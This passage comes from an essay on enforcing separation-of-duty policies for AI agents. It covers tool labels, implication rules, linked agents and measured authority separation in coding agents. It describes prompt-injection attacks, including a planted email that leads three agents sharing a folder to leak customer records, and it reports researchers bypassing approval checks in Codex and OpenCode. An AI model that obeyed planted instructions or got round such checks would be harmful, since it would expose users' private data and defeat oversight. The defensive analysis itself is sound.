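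Iyer and Babu acknowledge that a tool can be harmless alone and dangerous in combination, a danger that per-tool risk levels don't capture. Suppose an agent has CRM and Inbox, and gets Mailer once the user confirms a recipient. It then has all three labels. Even if the recipient is a genuine customer, a planted instruction could make the agent include another customer's records in the message. Their method doesn't prevent misuse of a tool after authorization. Exclusion constraints would have prevented the agent from ever holding all three bundles together.

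### When the tools change

Constraints can stop enforcing a policy when the permission assignment changes, as Li and colleagues warned, and an organization that connects agents to other companies' tools doesn't fully control that assignment. Many changes are harmless, however:

| Change | Must the company verify its constraints again? |
|---|---|
| A user gives an agent a new task | No, but it must check any new bundles the agent gets |
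| CRM gains another tool for reading customer records | No, because CRM already has the private label |
| A vendor removes a tool | No |
| CRM gains a tool for emailing customers | Yes, because CRM gains the send label |
| The company adds a bundle for an outside chat service | Yes, because the bundle reads untrusted messages and sends data |

If CRM gains a tool for emailing customers, an agent with CRM and Inbox has all three labels but breaks none of the six exact constraints. Regenerating the constraints replaces the two triples that contain CRM with an exclusion between CRM and Inbox. The company also has to scan its existing agents, because any that already have CRM and Inbox become dangerous as soon as the tool is available. The Triage bundle now has all three labels by itself, so no constraints can implement the policy until the company changes or removes that bundle.

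The computation is small for a policy this short. Even if 100 bundles carried each of the three labels, there would be only a million ways to choose one bundle for each label. A company could verify its constraints after every change to its tools.

Keeping the labels accurate is harder. Suppose the customer database starts to include messages that customers have typed into a web form. CRM now takes in untrusted content, although the names and descriptions of its tools haven't changed. Every Outreach agent, which reads the database and sends email, now warrants the third label. Verification would reveal the problem only if someone noticed the change and updated the label.

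A tool's description can also be a source of untrusted content, because an agent must read it to learn how to use the tool. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of descriptions supplied through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, and compare them to code that a program loads while running. By this reasoning, even a calculator from an unknown provider should carry the untrusted label until someone has reviewed its description.

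Web browsers can check that a script from another site hasn't changed since a website's developer approved it. A company could similarly keep a copy of each approved tool description and suspend the tool if the description changed. This wouldn't detect a change in what the provider's server does if the description stayed the same.

Meta suggests that tools could declare which of the three properties they involve, so that software could allow an action, block it or request approval. This would reduce the work of labelling, but the company would have to trust the tool provider's declarations.

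Giving a tool too many labels is safer than giving it too few. If the constraints enforce the policy with the extra labels, they also enforce it without them, because each agent then has fewer permissions than the company assumed. However, extra labels also lead the company to refuse some harmless agents. An unexamined tool would have to carry all three labels, so any bundle containing it would violate the policy even on its own. The company therefore has to keep new tools out of its bundles until someone has labelled them.

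## When tools and agents are not independent

Even accurate labels can be misleading if one tool can do the work of another. The formal model assumes that holding one permission never gives a user another, that different users are separate, and that a user's current permissions describe everything the user can do. These assumptions are reasonable for clerks in a purchasing department but often fail for agents.

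### Tools that provide other permissions

Suppose a company gives an agent a tool for running programs. If the machine that runs them stores internal documents and has internet access, a program can read the documents and send them out. A bundle labelled only "run" would therefore pass a check for bundles that combine access to private data with the ability to send it, although it provides both.

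When one permission implies another, the company can add the implied label to every bundle that carries the first. But some implications need several permissions together. An agent needs both an encrypted archive and its key to read the customer records inside, so it would be wrong to label a bundle "private" if it contains only one of them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "semantic privilege escalation" for a series of individually authorized tool calls whose combined effect exceeds what the agent's authorization was meant to allow. A check that examines one call at a time will not detect this.

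Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, represents such implications as Horn clauses, which are rules with one or more premises and a single conclusion. Here the company needs two:

- archive and key → private
- run → send

To find everything an agent holds, a program starts with the agent's own permissions and adds the conclusion of any rule whose premises are all present, repeating until nothing changes. An agent with untrusted, archive, key and run gains private and send, so it has all three dangerous labels. The computation takes time proportional to the total length of the rules, so the safety check for k = 2 remains fast.

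Spera found that 42.6% of 900 multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks included steps that depended on several earlier capabilities together. These were ordinary dependencies between tools, not security failures, and Spera works for a company that has filed a provisional patent on the method. Still, the figure suggests that an organization shouldn't assume every rule has just one premise.

The rules can also go into the SAT translation for verifying exclusion constraints. For k = 2, the solver looks for one agent that satisfies the constraints and holds every permission in the policy. The translation needs a variable for each permission, and clauses that require each permission to have a source:

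| Permission | Clause |
|---|---|
| send | not send, or some bundle supplies send, or run |
| private | not private, or some bundle supplies private, or archive |
| private | not private, or some bundle supplies private, or key |

Private needs two clauses because an agent without a bundle that supplies private directly must have both the archive and the key. With only the Horn clause, "not archive, or not key, or private", the solver could make private true without any source. If the rules form a circle, two permissions can count as each other's source, and the solver may report an agent that doesn't hold them. Recomputing that agent's permissions from its bundles exposes the false alarm. If the solver finds no agent, the constraints enforce the policy under the listed rules.

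Verification stays in coNP, because a program can still check a counterexample quickly. But one of the shortcuts for short policies, trying one bundle for each listed permission, could now miss a counterexample, because a permission may need more than one bundle, as private does here.

Spera also claims that it is coNP-complete to decide whether a given set of permissions is a minimal dangerous set. This can't be right unless P equals NP, because a program can decide it in polynomial time by computing what the whole set provides, then repeating the computation with each permission left out in turn. Listing every minimal dangerous set can take exponential time, because there can be exponentially many.

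### Implications nobody has listed

Adding a rule can give an agent more permissions but never takes any away. A counterexample therefore remains valid whatever rules the company discovers later, while a single missing rule can invalidate a proof that the constraints enforce the policy.

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) found an implied permission of this kind in OpenCode, a coding agent. OpenCode's Plan mode blocks the main agent's ordinary file-editing tool but still lets the agent run shell commands, which can also change files. Of the 599 outcomes tested, such as reading a credentials file or deleting a file outside the project, the same 537 were achievable in Plan mode as in the normal Build mode. Gemini CLI, a similar agent from Google, removes the shell in its Plan mode, which reduces the achievable outcomes from 552 to 76.

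A company cannot count on discovering every implication by analysing the programs an agent could run. Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that no algorithm can predict in general whether an agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. Their proof uses an agent that runs a harmless program and then runs the dangerous one only if the first finishes. Predicting whether this agent will run the dangerous program therefore requires predicting whether the harmless one finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve it for every program.

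With limits on memory and running time, the question becomes answerable but PSPACE-complete, which means answering it is as hard as solving any problem that needs only a polynomial amount of memory. Those problems include everything in NP and coNP, so most computer scientists would expect the question to be harder than verifying exclusion constraints.

Unlike the theorem, which concerns what an agent will do, a separation-of-duty policy concerns what it could do. The company can determine this crudely by assuming that the agent will run the worst program its machine allows. It then has to check only the machine's limits, instead of attempting an impossible analysis of programs. If the machine has no network connection and no access to private files, the bundle needs neither the send nor the private label, whatever the program is. The check can still go wrong, for example if someone overlooks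 a connection to another server.

### Three agents and a shared folder

Requiring several people to complete a task deters fraud because each of them has to agree to take part, and any of them might refuse or report it. Agents can combine their permissions without any such agreement. Suppose a company runs three agents, each with one dangerous label:

| Agent | Task | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Summarizes incoming email | untrusted |
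| Clerk | Looks up customer records | private |
| Sender | Emails finished reports | send |

All three agents can read and write files in the same folder. The policy ssod({private, untrusted, send}, 2) holds because no agent has all three labels. It would hold even with k = 3, because any two agents together lack one of the labels.

An attacker emails an instruction to Reader, which copies it into a summary. Clerk opens the summary, follows the instruction and saves customer records in the folder. Sender picks up the file and emails it to the address the attacker supplied. Each agent has used only its own permissions, but together they have leaked the records. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar attack through direct messages between agents. That attack is a case of the "confused deputy" problem, in which one program gets another to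 misuse its authority.

The company can catch this by treating linked agents as one user. It counts two agents as linked if either can pass data or instructions to the other, and gives each connected group the permissions of all its members. Reader, Clerk and Sender become one user with all three labels, so the safety check fails when repeated.

The program has to pool the agents' permissions before it applies the implication rules. If one agent can read the encrypted archive and another can read the key, the pair has the private label even though neither agent has it alone. Spera proves the general point with a small example in which two agents are safe separately but unsafe together because one rule needs a permission from each.

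For larger k, the check counts groups instead of agents. Suppose four agents each hold a different one of the four purchasing permissions. A purchase then takes all four agents, which satisfies e1, the policy that requires at least three. If one folder links the first two agents and another links the last two, there are only two groups, which violates e1.

Exclusion constraints that apply to each agent separately can't prevent this, because Reader, Clerk and Sender need only one bundle each. The constraints have to apply to each linked group as if it were a single agent. Verification then works as before, since the definitions don't depend on what a user is. But opening a shared folder can now violate a constraint, so the company has to check new links as well as new bundles.

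If the lists of links and implications are complete, this method misses no dangerous combination, but it can raise many false alarms. It ignores the direction of a link, so it would merge the three agents even if Reader could read the folder but never write to it. It also ignores what a link can carry, and treats a channel that transmits only order numbers the same as one that transmits whole documents. Agents that are linked only indirectly are merged too. If Reader shares a folder with Clerk, and Clerk shares another with Sender, all three become one user. A single folder open to every agent would merge all the company's agents, and any policy would then fail if the agents together held all its permissions.

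Agents may also share an underlying model or an operator. Text that misleads one copy of a model will probably mislead another, but the attacker still has to get the text to each copy and move data between them. Without a shared folder or some other channel, the attacker's email never reaches Clerk. Sharing a model is more worrying when one agent reviews another's actions, because the same text might mislead both.

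Whether to merge agents with the same operator depends on whom the policy is meant to restrain. If Bob operates both an ordering agent and a payment agent, he can tell one to place an order and the other to pay for it. A policy against employee fraud should therefore count both agents' permissions as Bob's.

### An influence graph with a threshold

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a more selective way to find dangerous links. The method first measures the distance between two resources in the organization's hierarchy:

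distance = F × 2^−(2D+1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, counting the whole organization as depth 0. F ranges from 1 to 2 and is larger for more sensitive resources. In Parisel's example, Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, which is at depth 1. With F = 1.75, the distance between a Finance resource and an Engineering resource is 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875.

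The influence graph has an arrow from agent U to agent V if two conditions hold:

1. U can write to a resource that V can read, or the two agents can communicate directly.
2. The influence potential from U to V is at least a threshold θ, which the organization chooses.

For a shared resource, the influence potential is the greatest distance between anything U can write and anything V can read. For direct communication, it is the greatest distance between any of their actions. Parisel treats communication as two-way because even a reply to a delegated task can contain planted instructions.

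An agent's "effective autonomy" consists of its own actions and those of every agent it can reach by following arrows. The collusion test flags two agents, U and V, in any of these cases:

- U can approve access for V, and U can influence V.
- U can approve access for V, and V can influence U.
- U can influence V, and their effective autonomy reaches two areas that the organization wants to keep separate.

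A system satisfies least autonomy if the test flags no agents, the organization has explicitly authorized every arrow, and no agent's effective autonomy spans more than a set distance. Parisel's example uses θ = 0.21875 and a maximum span of 0.5. In one case, a requesting agent writes evidence that an approving agent reads before deciding whether to release something to the requester. Both agents stay within the 0.5 limit, but the test flags them because the requester can influence the decision on its own request.

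For Reader, Clerk and Sender, the result depends on the threshold. If arrows run from Reader to Clerk and from Clerk to Sender, Reader's effective autonomy includes all three dangerous abilities. But if all their resources belong to one department at depth 3, no distance can exceed 2 × 1/128, or about 0.016, so at Parisel's threshold the graph has no arrows and the analysis misses the leak. Setting θ to zero would keep every link. The threshold selects links that cross large organizational distances, which aren't necessarily the most dangerous. Parisel acknowledges that the distance doesn't measure the severity of an action. For example, the distance between reading a file and deleting it is zero.

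The collusion test also separates areas only in pairs, so it can't express a policy under which any two of three labels are harmless together but all three are dangerous. The company could instead run an ordinary safety check on each agent's effective autonomy. Either way, finding all the influence potentials for 1,000 agents with 20 actions each takes at most about 400 million comparisons, which is manageable.

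Parisel states several other limits. The model doesn't represent time, task progress, conditional approvals or delays in revoking access, so it can overstate or understate the risk. A path of arrows doesn't prove that data can travel along it, because each step may involve a different resource. The results also depend on an accurate description of the organization and its permissions. The paper is a preprint by one author, and its only demonstration is an invented system of ten agents. Without data from deployments, readers can't tell how often the method would catch real problems or raise false alarms.

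### How many participants an outcome takes

Chen and colleagues studied existing products. For each of their 599 outcomes, they looked for the smallest group of participants that could bring it about. Participants include the assistant that carries out the work, a user who approves its requests, and a language model that reviews them. Authority separation is the average size of these smallest groups, over all outcomes that the system can achieve. They examined 13 configurations of OpenCode, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex, including these:

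| Product and mode | Achievable outcomes | Authority separation |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask for approval | 597 | 1.467 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 537 | 1.000 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 1.857 |
| Gemini CLI, Default with Model Review | 552 | 2.837 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 1.013 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo with Model Review | 552 | 1.993 |

Codex's Full Access mode adds only two achievable outcomes, but it lets the assistant achieve 279 others without a second participant. Even in Ask mode, the assistant can achieve 318 outcomes alone. For a policy that requires k participants, the company needs to know whether the smallest group that can achieve the outcome it wants to prevent has at least k members, and the average can hide this.

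Adding agents doesn't necessarily increase separation of duty. A Codex assistant can start other assistants with the same permissions, and each of them can do alone whatever the original can. Chen and colleagues call this authority replication. A required reviewer, by contrast, increases the number of participants who have to act together.

They count every reviewer as a separate participant, however independent or careful it is. If the company counted the assistant and the reviewing model as one user, the figure for Gemini's Yolo mode with Model Review would fall from 1.993 back to 1.013. Human reviewers may also provide less protection than the count suggests, since Chen and colleagues note that people approve most permission requests.

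Any route the researchers missed could only lower the number of participants an outcome requires, so the true separation may be lower than they report. They found ways around some approval checks in Codex and OpenCode. In Codex, a sandbox still prevented the agent from deleting files outside the project without a second participant. OpenCode had no sandbox around its shell, so an agent could delete such files alone.

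### Data that remains after access ends

Agents' current permissions may not show what remains from earlier work, just as Bob's open order remained when he moved to Finance. Suppose Clerk saves customer records in the shared folder, and the company then deletes Clerk on Monday and creates Sender on Tuesday. A scan now finds no private label, because no current agent can access the customer database. Sender can still read the saved records and email them, even though it and Clerk never existed at the same time.

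The folder therefore needs its own labels. Once an agent that has handled private data can write to it, the folder should carry the private label until someone clears or reviews its contents. The same applies to untrusted content. Any agent that reads the folder then receives both labels, even if the agents that wrote the files no longer exist.

Counting every bundle a single agent has had since its context was last empty is stricter than necessary. "Private" and "untrusted" describe what the agent has taken in, so they should last as long as its context or saved notes. "Send" describes what the agent can do, so it ends when the company removes the sending tool, unless the agent has kept another way to send data, such as a scheduled program or a copied password.

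For agents whose permissions change from task to task, Christodorescu and colleagues suggest writing policies in a language that supports formal reasoning, so that software can determine how each new policy changes the agent's overall privileges. Lasting labels would be a simple version of this approach. But a long-running agent would accumulate labels until the company had to refuse it new tools or clear its context.

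### Static checks as a screen

Defenders of static analysis can accept all these problems and still argue for checking permissions before agents run. The check can overestimate each agent's abilities and reject anything that might be dangerous, so it doesn't have to predict what an agent will do. It would have rejected the support agent with CRM, Inbox and Webhook without anyone having to guess what an attacker might write. Parisel recommends a similar use for the influence graph, where a positive result identifies a configuration that "warrants review" but doesn't prove that an attack has occurred.

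Relying on a model to refuse bad requests also has a weakness. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a probabilistic monitor denies unauthorized access 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. But an agent with no direct or indirect way to send data can't leak it, however persuasive the attacker's instructions are.

This argument is sound, but a static check is conservative only if its inputs are conservative too. As with labels, listing too many links is safer than listing too few. The company should treat agents as linked, and code-execution tools as carrying every label, until it has evidence that they are isolated. It can then resolve a false alarm by giving two agents separate folders or removing a machine's network connection. It should also test that isolation, for example by checking if a file written by Reader can reach Clerk by another route.
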